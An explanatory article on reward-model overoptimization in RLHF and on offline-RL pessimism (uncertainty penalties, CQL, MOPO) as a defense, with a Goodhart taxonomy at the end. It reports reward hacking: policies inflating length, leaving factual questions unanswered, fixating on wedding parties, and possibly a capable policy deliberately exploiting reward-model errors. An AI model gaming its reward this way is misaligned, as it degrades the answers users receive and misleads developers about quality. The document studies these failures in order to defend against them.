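# Pessimism from offline reinforcement learning as a defense against reward-model overoptimization

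## What is reward-model overoptimization, and why is it a fixed-data problem?

Developers often train a language model to score well under a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how people would judge a response. These predictions contain errors. Reward-model overoptimization happens when training goes on so long that the language model's score keeps rising because of those errors while its responses get worse.

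Offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to make good decisions from a fixed dataset, handles a similar problem with pessimism. Pessimism means judging each option by a cautious lower estimate of its value instead of the best guess. Whether it also works for language models depends on how closely the two problems match, which depends on how developers build and use reward models.

### From comparisons to a trained model

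The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model that has learned to continue text and fine-tunes it on example responses that people wrote. Good examples are expensive, and no single response is correct for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. The rest of the procedure relies on such comparisons.

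In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. For each post they gathered summaries from several sources, including the model in training, its starting version and the post's author, and paid labelers to pick the better summary in each pair. This produced 64,832 comparisons, a kind of record called preference data. OpenAI followed the same order for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes collecting human comparisons of model outputs and then using them as the reward signal.

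The next step turns the comparisons into a score. The developer takes a language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y, and fits it with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ beats y₂, given x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the probabilities, so comparisons can show only how much better one response is than another, not how good either is. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention at the average score of the human-written summaries.

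In the last step the language model itself, now called the policy, learns to produce high-scoring responses. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often one named PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The developer also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the reference policy. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, the training maximizes

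average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy produces, of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A policy that gives only the best-scoring tenth of the reference policy's responses, in their original proportions, lies log 10, or about 2.3 nats, away. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, and it holds the policy near the kind of text that the reward model met in its own training.

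### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also optimize against a reward model without training the policy at all. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Larger n means stronger optimization, and a short formula gives its KL divergence from the reference policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula by replacing each response with its rank u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. A random response's rank is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats for n = 1,000, so a hundred times as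 many samples add only about 4.5 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, as is generally true of long, open-ended answers. For short answers it can be far too high. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

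### When the score rises and the quality falls

The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which training raises. The gold reward is the score that represents what people actually want. In real training nobody can measure the gold reward for every response, because each measurement would take a human judgment. Experimenters therefore often use a larger or better reward model in place of the human, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for the measurements covered in a later section. Overoptimization is the stage of training or selection at which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls.

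Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization using human judges. They trained a series of policies against one early reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues described the summaries from an overoptimized policy as "clearly long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies".

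Length is the easiest of these errors to follow. A longer answer often covers more, so labelers often prefer it, and a reward model that fits their choices can come to reward length for its own sake. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about three quarters of the time, but the largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested on such edits scored it higher less than two thirds of the time. A policy can easily add words, so training pushes it toward longer answers. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that longer output accounted for most of the reward gains in three settings. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the fine-tuned starting models, so some of the apparent benefit of RLHF in those settings may have come from evaluators preferring longer answers.

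Length inflation persists in recent models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training against a reward model doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A method that corrects for length kept answers at 1,178 tokens and matched or exceeded the quality gains of standard training, so those gains did not require longer answers.

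In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against small reward models and used two larger reward models as the gold standard. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by gold reward. In the pairing where answers grew most, from 218 to 847 tokens, the unmatched share was 43%, and growth in length was associated with roughly 30% of that share, though this estimate is correlational. Other errors mattered too. Policies trained against one reward model left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Gold reward mostly levelled off rather than falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. The runs therefore stopped around the onset of overoptimization.

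Optimizing a policy against a reward model with little restraint can produce absurd results. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally overoptimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment, until the policy steered its outputs toward a wedding party whatever the prompt.

Small reward errors can have large effects under the KL-penalized objective. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the probability of that response relative to a correctly rated one grows by a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is about 7 with β = 0.5 and about 22,000 with β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the harm from optimizing the proxy in place of the gold reward increases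 exponentially as the penalty weakens. A reward model that is accurate on average can therefore still be a poor target, because optimization shifts probability toward the responses that the reward model overrates.

### The offline correspondence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting, receiving a reward and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead produce a policy from a fixed dataset of past actions and their results, much as a hospital might derive a treatment rule from old patient files without experimenting on anyone. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) write in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that the main difficulty is that the learner cannot explore behavior absent from the data. If the files contain only three patients who took a rare drug and all three recovered, a learner that trusts the average recovery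 rate will prescribe the drug to everybody.

Theorists usually analyze RLHF as a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the learner sees a context, takes one action, and receives one reward. The prompt is the context, the response is the action, and a person's judgment of the response is the reward. A language model produces its response token by token, but each step only appends the chosen token to the text, with no outside randomness. As Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Importance of Online Data*, this means the whole response can be treated as a single action.

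Under this mapping, RLHF looks like an offline problem. The policy can generate any response, but the reward model was trained on judgments collected before policy training began, about responses that other models or people wrote. There are too many possible responses for any dataset to represent them all. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) attribute overoptimization to this limited coverage. Early in training, the policy's responses resemble those that labelers compared, and the proxy tracks the gold reward. As the proxy score rises, the responses move away from the data, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

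The KL penalty slows this movement but does not bound the error. Song and colleagues note that a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference policy can still make particular responses far more probable than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a billion tries and the trained policy gives it once in a hundred. That response is now ten million times as probable, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats if the policy otherwise stays the same.

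The correspondence with classical offline reinforcement learning is only partial. In the classical setting, the learner knows neither the rewards nor how the environment would respond to a new action. A language model developer lacks only the rewards, and can sample new responses from the policy, score them with the reward model and measure the KL divergence directly. This difference explains why papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently. Song and colleagues call PPO-style training "online" because the policy keeps generating new responses, whereas Xiong and colleagues call it offline when no new human judgments are collected.

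Developers can also collect new judgments. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining on all the data so far, and some later batches included summaries from policies already optimized against earlier reward models. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic and the Llama 2 team at Meta typically repeated this cycle weekly, and Llama 2 started from 1.5 million open-source comparisons. Liu and colleagues describe methods that spend a labeling budget on the most informative comparisons, chiefly pairs whose features differ strongly but whose outcome is hard to predict.

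Collecting new labels helps limit overoptimization. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that online collection lets the learner focus its data on high-quality policies but costs more, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, with diminishing gains. During training, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random share of responses and penalized those that the proxy had overrated. With the expected penalty held constant, raising the share from 2% to 20% improved the policy's win rate by about four points. Their gold scores came from a model, so the checks were inexpensive, but with human judges each check would take labeler time.

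The data stay fixed between rounds of labeling, so the policy trains against a reward model that has not yet been corrected on the responses the policy is about to produce. Each round is therefore an offline reinforcement learning problem, which is the argument for using pessimism, the offline remedy. Pessimism has a mathematical guarantee, but only under conditions on the data and on the estimate of error. Practical defenses for language models adapt the idea in several ways, such as training several reward models and distrusting responses on which they disagree, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, or building caution into the training objective. Whether these defenses meet the conditions for the guarantee is still an open question.

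## What does offline reinforcement learning theory prove about pessimism?

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proved the best-known guarantee for pessimism. If a learner subtracts from every estimated reward a penalty at least as large as the estimation error, its loss relative to the best possible policy is at most twice the penalty on the actions that policy would take. Errors on other actions do not raise this limit, however large they are.

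### Where a learner loses value

The simplest setting is a bandit with a single context. Let r(a) be the true average reward of action a, and let q(a) be the score by which the learner ranks actions. The learner picks the action â, and the best action is a*. The learner's shortfall, r(a*) − r(â), splits exactly into three parts:

shortfall = [q(â) − r(â)] + [r(a*) − q(a*)] + [q(a*) − q(â)]

Jin and colleagues call these parts, in order, spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimization error. Spurious correlation is how much the learner overrates the action it picked. Intrinsic uncertainty is how much it underrates the best action. Optimization error is the loss from not picking the top-scoring action, and it is never positive for a learner that picks that action. In problems with many steps, the same split holds with each part summed over the steps.

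"Spurious correlation" refers to the learner using the same data to estimate rewards and to choose an action. Even if each estimate is right on average, a learner that picks the highest one tends to choose an action whose reward was overestimated by chance, so the chosen action's error does not average to zero. The best action's error does, because which action is best does not depend on the data.

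### A bandit with 101 actions

Suppose every reward is 0 or 1. The dataset contains 1,000 tries of one action, whose average reward of 0.7 matches its true mean, and two tries each of 100 other actions, all with a true mean of 0.4. A greedy rule picks the action with the highest observed average.

Each rarely tried action has a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of showing two successes, for an observed average of 1.0. Typically about 16 of the hundred will do so, and the chance that none does is 0.84¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 37 million. The greedy rule will pick one of these actions and earn 0.4. Its total shortfall of 0.3 is the sum of 0.6 from overestimating the chosen action (spurious correlation), 0 from estimating the best action correctly (intrinsic uncertainty) and 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 from the optimization term.

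The greedy rule would go wrong 16% of the time with one rarely tried action and 83% of the time with ten. A language model chooses among far more possible responses.

A pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty first. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a suitable one. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true mean by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With A actions and a tolerated failure probability ξ, we can allow each action a failure chance of ξ/A, so that the chances add up to at most ξ. Solving for t gives

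penalty = √( ln(2A/ξ) / 2n )

With A = 101 and ξ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 8.3, and the actions score as follows.

| Action | Tries | Observed average | Penalty | Lower bound | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tried | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Rarely tried, two successes | 2 | 1.00 | 1.44 | −0.44 | 0.40 |
| Rarely tried, one success | 2 | 0.50 | 1.44 | −0.94 | 0.40 |
| Rarely tried, no success | 2 | 0.00 | 1.44 | −1.44 | 0.40 |

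The pessimistic rule picks the well-tried action and earns 0.7. For the action with two lucky successes, the penalty of 1.44 overestimates the actual error of 0.6, but the rule still works because the penalty only has to be at least as large as the error.

### The general guarantee

Jin and colleagues define when a penalty is large enough. A function Γ(x, a) of the context x and the action a is an uncertainty quantifier at level ξ if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the collection of the data, the estimation error is no larger than Γ(x, a) for every context and every action at once. The bound must hold for all of them at once because, if each of the 101 penalties had a separate 5% chance of failing, about five could fail, and a learner that picks the highest-scoring action would tend to pick one whose penalty had failed.

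For a bandit the proof takes one line. Let r̂(a) be the estimated reward, and let the score be q(a) = r̂(a) − Γ(a). Then

r(â) ≥ q(â) ≥ q(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The first step holds because q never exceeds the true reward when Γ is valid. The second holds because the learner picked the highest score. In the last step, the estimate for the best action may be too low by as much as Γ(a*), and the penalty subtracts another Γ(a*), which explains the factor of two. The bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty about the chosen action, so spurious correlation no longer adds to it. In the example, the shortfall is at most 2 × 0.064, or about 0.13, with at least 95% probability.

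The same argument works with any other action in place of a*. The learner's reward is therefore at least the maximum of r(a) − 2Γ(a) over all actions, so the learner does nearly as well as or better than every action that the data support well, not just the optimal one.

The guarantee is weaker when the best action is among the rarely tried ones. Suppose one of the hundred had a true mean of 0.9. The pessimistic rule would still pick the well-tried action and lose 0.2, and the theorem would guarantee only a loss below 2.88, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If its observed average matched its true mean, the better action would need about 60 tries before its lower bound exceeded the well-tried action's 0.64.

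Jin and colleagues proved their result for problems with many steps, such as a course of treatment in which each decision changes the patient's condition. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. For every state and action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts the penalty Γ, and clips the result to the range that the remaining rewards allow. It then picks the top-scoring action in each state and carries that score back to the previous step, so a path that leads into poorly recorded states scores badly from its first step. The shortfall is at most twice the average total penalty along the best policy's path. For a language model whose whole response counts as a single action, the algorithm simply estimates each response's reward, subtracts the penalty and picks the response with the highest result.

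Because the bound depends only on the best policy's path, the learned policy can beat the one that collected the data. If a hospital gave most patients a poor drug and a sizable minority a good one, how close the learner gets to the best treatment depends on the records of the good drug, and the other records do no harm. Jin and colleagues call this the oracle property, because the learner does as well as if it had known in advance which records mattered.

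### The penalty in the linear case

Counting tries works only when the same action comes up repeatedly. To handle new actions, Jin and colleagues assume that each context and action has a known list of d numbers, its features φ, and that the average reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. In problems with several steps, the probabilities of the next state must be linear in the features too. The learner estimates the weights by regression and uses the penalty

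Γ = β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over the dataset

The matrix Λ measures how much data lies in each direction of feature space, and β is a scaling factor. If there are two features and the dataset holds 100 observations, all with φ = (1, 0), then Λ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. The square root is 0.10 for another action with features (1, 0) and 1.0 for an action with features (0, 1). It is 0.17 for an untried action with features (0.99, 0.14), which resembles the recorded ones, and 0.80 for one with features (0.6, 0.8). If every action has its own feature, the penalty for an action tried n times is β/√(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows, like the bandit penalty.

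If the weights have a Gaussian prior and the noise has variance one, the square root is also the standard deviation of the predicted reward given the data. Many practical methods try to approximate this standard deviation by measuring how much the predictions of several models differ.

For Γ to be a valid quantifier, β must grow with the number of features d. Jin and colleagues proved validity with β proportional to d times the number of steps, and splitting the data across the steps reduces the factor d to √d. If the data cover the best policy's path well, the shortfall then falls as 1/√K, where K is the number of observations. In a one-step problem the bound scales as d/√K, up to constants and logarithms, so with 1,000 features it takes on the order of a million observations for the bound to drop below the full range of the reward.

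They also proved that no method can do much better. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a valid dataset on which the expected ratio of the shortfall to the sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the best policy's path is at least some fixed constant. Pessimistic value iteration guarantees a ratio of at most 2β, so it is minimax optimal up to the factor β and constants, meaning that no algorithm's worst case can be better by more than that.

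### Covering one good policy

The penalty along the best policy's path is small only if the dataset contains the actions on that path. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures this with a coefficient C. For a policy π, C is the smallest number such that π takes each action in each context at most C times as often as the two appear together in the data. If C is 1, π itself could have produced the data.

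In the 101-action example, the well-tried action accounts for 1,000 of the 1,200 tries, so C for the best policy is 1.2. Earlier theory usually required a bound on this ratio for every policy. A policy that always takes one of the rarely tried actions takes it 600 times as often as it appears in the data, so the older requirement gives a coefficient of 600 for the same dataset.

Rashidinejad and colleagues analyzed a bandit rule with the same penalty as in the example. Its expected shortfall is at most a constant times √(C·log(2NA)/N), where N is the total number of tries. They proved that the greedy rule has no such guarantee. For any dataset of 500 or more tries, there is a problem with C no larger than 1.1 in which the greedy rule's expected shortfall is close to 0.3. They illustrate the failure with a simpler case, in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give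 a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain a single try of one of the others and its reward was 1, the greedy rule picks that action and loses 0.25 in average reward.

A bound on C for one policy also gives a guarantee relative to that policy, even if it is not the best one. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the best action that the data support without having seen the ideal action.

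When the best action makes up most of the data, simply picking the most frequent action also works. When C is below 2, this rule's error shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset, faster than the pessimistic rule's. But it does worse than the pessimistic rule if the example's dataset instead has 300 tries of the action with mean 0.7, 700 tries of an action with mean 0.5, and the same hundred rarely tried actions. Picking the most frequent action then earns 0.5, and the greedy rule earns 0.4. The pessimistic rule compares lower bounds of about 0.58 and 0.42 for the two common actions and earns 0.7.

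Rashidinejad and colleagues also proved that no single penalty strength gives the best rate in a bandit both when C is 1.5 and when C is 6. With two or more contexts, one penalty strength is optimal for every value of C, up to logarithmic factors. The pessimistic rule's shortfall is then of order √(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N, where S is the number of contexts. If no context repeats, S is at least as large as N and the bound gives no guarantee. Users rarely send a language model the same prompt twice, so a useful guarantee must use data from some prompts to learn about others, as the linear features do.

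### The case against pessimism as the optimal rule

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) challenged the claim that pessimism is optimal. They studied bandits in which the number of times each action is tried is fixed in advance. They scored each action by its observed average plus α/√n, where n is the number of times that action was tried. The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, greedy when it is zero, and optimistic when it is positive. They proved that every α within a wide range achieves the same worst-case shortfall, up to logarithmic factors. The worst case depends on the least-tried action, whose value remains uncertain by about 1/√n whichever rule the learner uses.

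In the same example, if the hundred rarely tried actions had a true mean of 0.9 instead of 0.4, the greedy rule would earn 0.9 and the pessimistic rule would still earn 0.7. Xiao and colleagues found more generally that pessimism does well when the data cover at least one good action thoroughly, while optimism needs thorough coverage of all the bad actions, so that any remaining uncertainty lies with good ones. The greedy rule's bound is small only if both conditions hold.

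The condition for optimism is harder to meet when there are many actions. Xiao and colleagues compared the bounds for the two rules, assuming that a random subset of k actions has been tried many times. Pessimism has the better bound with probability at least 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two actions and 99% for a hundred. In their simulations, the share of problems in which pessimism performed best approached 100% as the number of actions grew. This favors pessimism for language models, although the responses in a preference dataset are not chosen at random.

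Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case-optimal rule on every problem. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems. On one of them, a rule that leans towards the first action beats an even-handed rule by a ratio that grows without limit as data accumulate. The result is less damaging than the ratio suggests, because both rules have exponentially small shortfalls in these problems.

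To distinguish the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules, Xiao and colleagues weight each problem by how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action. Under this criterion, pessimism is nearly optimal, and the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. They interpret the lower bound of Jin and colleagues in the same way, since it divides a policy's shortfall from the best policy by the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Rashidinejad and colleagues get a similar effect by considering only problems in which the data contain the best action often enough.

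The disagreement is about which problems should count. Pessimism has a provable advantage if the data are informative about a good choice, but not if the learner must also allow for the best choice being one that nobody recorded. A language model that already gives decent answers fits the first case fairly well. Pessimism will keep it near good answers that people have judged, so it will miss any better answers they haven't judged.

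### How deep learning methods loosened the theory

Neural networks have neither counts nor fixed linear features from which to compute uncertainty. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) notes that precise uncertainty estimates exist only for small tabular problems and linear ones. Designers of larger systems therefore either replaced the uncertainty quantifier with a heuristic or did without one.

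Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) took the first route in *MOPO*, for tasks such as controlling simulated robots. Their method learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and trains the policy inside that model, subtracting λ·u(s, a) from the reward, where u estimates the model's error in state s under action a. They call u admissible if it is at least as large as the true error everywhere. In that case, the learned policy's true return is at least the maximum, over all policies, of a policy's true return minus 2λ times the total u along its path in the learned model. This guarantee has the same form as that of Jin and colleagues. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) connects the two by showing that the linear penalty can serve as an admissible u in linear problems.

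In their experiments, Yu and colleagues use a different u. They train several neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, and set u to the largest predicted standard deviation. They say this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". They set λ by hand because the theoretical value applies only to an admissible u.

The heuristic often helped. In one test, the data came from a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forward, and the new task rewarded running at a 30-degree angle. The method scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, and the best recorded run would have scored 2,312. On a standard benchmark where an expert scores about 100, the method had the highest average on six of 12 datasets. But on one dataset that included expert runs, it scored 24, while imitating the recorded actions scored 112 and the same approach without a penalty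 scored 56. If the theorem's assumptions had held, the learner should have competed with any policy whose results the model predicts well, which would rule out most of that gap. So the heuristic, its weight or the training must have failed to meet those assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which uses the largest standard deviation across an ensemble as its penalty, also notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the data include expert behavior.

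A heuristic penalty can also fail in a way that changing its weight won't fix. Suppose that, in the 101-action example, a faulty estimator gives one lucky action a penalty of 0.05 instead of 1.44. With weight λ, that action scores 1 − 0.05λ and the good action scores 0.7 − 0.064λ, so the bad action scores higher for every λ. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the general point that a very strong penalty drives the policy toward actions whose uncertainty the estimator understates. They proposed limiting how far the policy may move from the data-collecting policy, with tighter limits where uncertainty is high. At the strictest setting, this method imitates the data-collecting policy. It consistently outperformed the penalty approach when both used the same imperfect uncertainty estimates.

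Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined the most popular heuristic, disagreement within an ensemble, in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that in linear problems, the spread of an ensemble's estimates approximates Jin and colleagues' penalty. With neural networks, penalizing only the actions in the dataset did not control the estimates for other actions, so they also had to sample new actions from the current policy during training and penalize those.

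Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) avoided uncertainty estimates in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that such estimates must be very accurate to be useful in offline learning and that earlier methods based on them had generally performed poorly. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the training objective that lowers the estimated value of actions the current policy favors and raises the estimated value of actions in the data.

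In a one-step problem, we can solve this objective exactly. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy takes action a, p(a) the share of the dataset that a makes up, and α the strength of the added term. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

estimated value of a = observed average − α · [π(a)/p(a) − 1]

In the original example with α = 0.01, CQL penalizes a policy that always takes the well-tried action by 0.002 and one that always takes a single rarely tried action by about 6. CQL therefore makes the same choice as the lower-bound rule, but its penalty depends on the proportions of the data, not the amount. If the dataset were 100 times larger, each rarely tried action would have 200 tries and a fairly accurate average, but its penalty would still be about 6 unless the developer reduced α. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for a guarantee does shrink as data accumulate.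 The KL penalty in RLHF has the same limitation, because it ignores how much data the reward model was trained on.

The formula also gives a bonus to any action that the policy takes less often than the data do, so CQL's estimates are not lower bounds for every action. Kumar and colleagues proved the weaker result that, for a large enough α, the average estimate over the policy's own actions is below the policy's true value. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), without approximation error, the Pearson χ² divergence between the policy and the data, another measure of distance between distributions, governs the size of the underestimate.

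Kumar and colleagues report that CQL's final returns were two to five times those of earlier methods on many tasks. On three tasks where they compared predicted with actual returns, CQL underestimated the returns, as intended, while the alternatives, including the minimum over an ensemble, tended to overestimate them. Bai and colleagues object that CQL also avoids actions that are close to the data but not in it, even though a good uncertainty estimate would allow a small penalty for them.

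### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee above is both true and useful only if five conditions hold. Practical defenses for reward models may not meet them, and a later section checks each one.

1. The true environment generated the data. The rewards in the dataset must come from the same process that will reward the learned policy, a condition that Jin and colleagues call compliance. The people who collect the data may choose actions however they like, and may even improve their choices as results come in. Hospital records from before a change in a drug's formula would violate the condition. Reward models learn from comparisons instead of observed rewards, which calls for a separate proof.

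2. The penalty is a valid uncertainty quantifier everywhere. With the stated probability, it must cover the error for every context and every action at once, including actions that nobody has tried. A penalty that is right on average is not enough, because the learner seeks out the exceptions.

3. The true reward is among the functions that the model can represent, an assumption known as realizability. The general theorem does not need it, but the proof that the linear penalty is valid does. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary neural-network features violates realizability and can produce misleading confidence. He also describes offline learning without realizability as poorly understood.

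4. The data cover at least one good policy. The inequality still holds if they do not, but the bound becomes too large to be of use. With no coverage at all, according to Steier, no method can reliably improve a policy without further assumptions.

5. The data stay fixed while the policy trains. A learner that can test its choices should often do the opposite of what pessimism recommends, and standard online algorithms add the same Γ to their estimates as a bonus, because trying an uncertain action produces information. If developers collect new labels, both the estimates and the penalty change, and the quantifier must be valid for the enlarged dataset.

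## Which kinds of Goodhart failure can pessimism address?

Pessimism protects against errors caused by too little data. A reward model can also be wrong for other reasons, which AI safety researchers discuss under the name Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Gao and colleagues give the better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

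In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in an online post that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, defined each one and gave a simple model of it.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Picking the response with the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score. A reward model trained on hasty, inconsistent judgments will contain such errors.

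Suppose that the proxy score s of a response is its gold reward x plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The probability of a particular x, given the score, is then proportional to

exp(−x²/2σ²) · exp(−(s − x)²/2σ²)

Since x² + (s − x)² = 2(x − s/2)² + s²/2, and the last term does not depend on x, the gold reward given s has a normal distribution with mean s/2. At a proxy score of 3, the expected gold reward is 1.5, and noise accounts for the other 1.5. With unequal variances, the expected gold reward is s times the gold reward's share of the total variance. If the noise has three times the variance of the gold reward, the expected gold reward at a score of 3 is only 0.75.

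The prediction still rises with the score, so the top-scoring response remains the best choice. With equal variances and σ = 1, best-of-100 sampling gets an average gold reward of about 1.8, compared with 2.5 from selecting on the gold reward directly. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this loss unavoidable with any inexact measure. But this effect cannot make the gold reward fall as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, so they concluded that some other mechanism or a different kind of noise must be involved. Heavy-tailed errors, covered in a later section, are one candidate.

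Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose the gold reward of an answer with L tokens is L/100 − L²/80,000, which peaks at 2 points for 400 tokens and falls back to zero at 800. If people have rated only answers of 50 to 150 tokens, where the curve is almost straight, a reward model that fits a straight line will match the average rating within about 0.02 points at every length in that range. For 800 tokens, the same line predicts 6.1 points. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency and distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the process itself differs beyond some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for.

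Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on a proxy that merely correlates with the goal. The reward for length described earlier is an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding an answer adds length without information. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to pad, whereas best-of-n sampling largely avoids this failure because it only selects among answers the reference policy already gives, and the longer ones do tend to be more informative.

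Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals of its own. In a possibly apocryphal story, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. For a reward model, the adversary might be a paid labeler who always favors answers that recommend a certain product, or a capable policy that works out which answers the reward model overrates and produces them on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use such strategies and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

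The categories overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that "regressional" describes something Goodhart's original law did not cover. The regressional case is still the most instructive for judging pessimism, because it separates how large the errors are from how much their size varies between responses.

### When a penalty changes the choice

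Pessimism does nothing about uniform noise, because when every response is equally uncertain, a pessimistic learner subtracts the same penalty c from every score. Scores of 3 and 2.5 become 3 − c and 2.5 − c, so best-of-n sampling picks the same response as before. KL-penalized training also produces the same policy. It gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp((r − c)/β), and the factor exp(−c/β) cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

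The right correction for the equal-variance example is to halve every score. This does not change the ranking either, but in KL-penalized training it has the same effect as doubling β. A developer whose only problem is uniform noise should therefore optimize less strongly.

Pessimism matters when uncertainty differs between responses. Suppose response A scores 3 with a noise standard deviation of 1, and response B scores 2.5 with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. If the gold reward has variance 1, the formula above predicts 1.5 for A and 2.3 for B. Subtracting one standard deviation of noise from each score gives 2.0 and 2.2, so the pessimistic rule also ranks B higher, and it doesn't require knowing how gold rewards are distributed.

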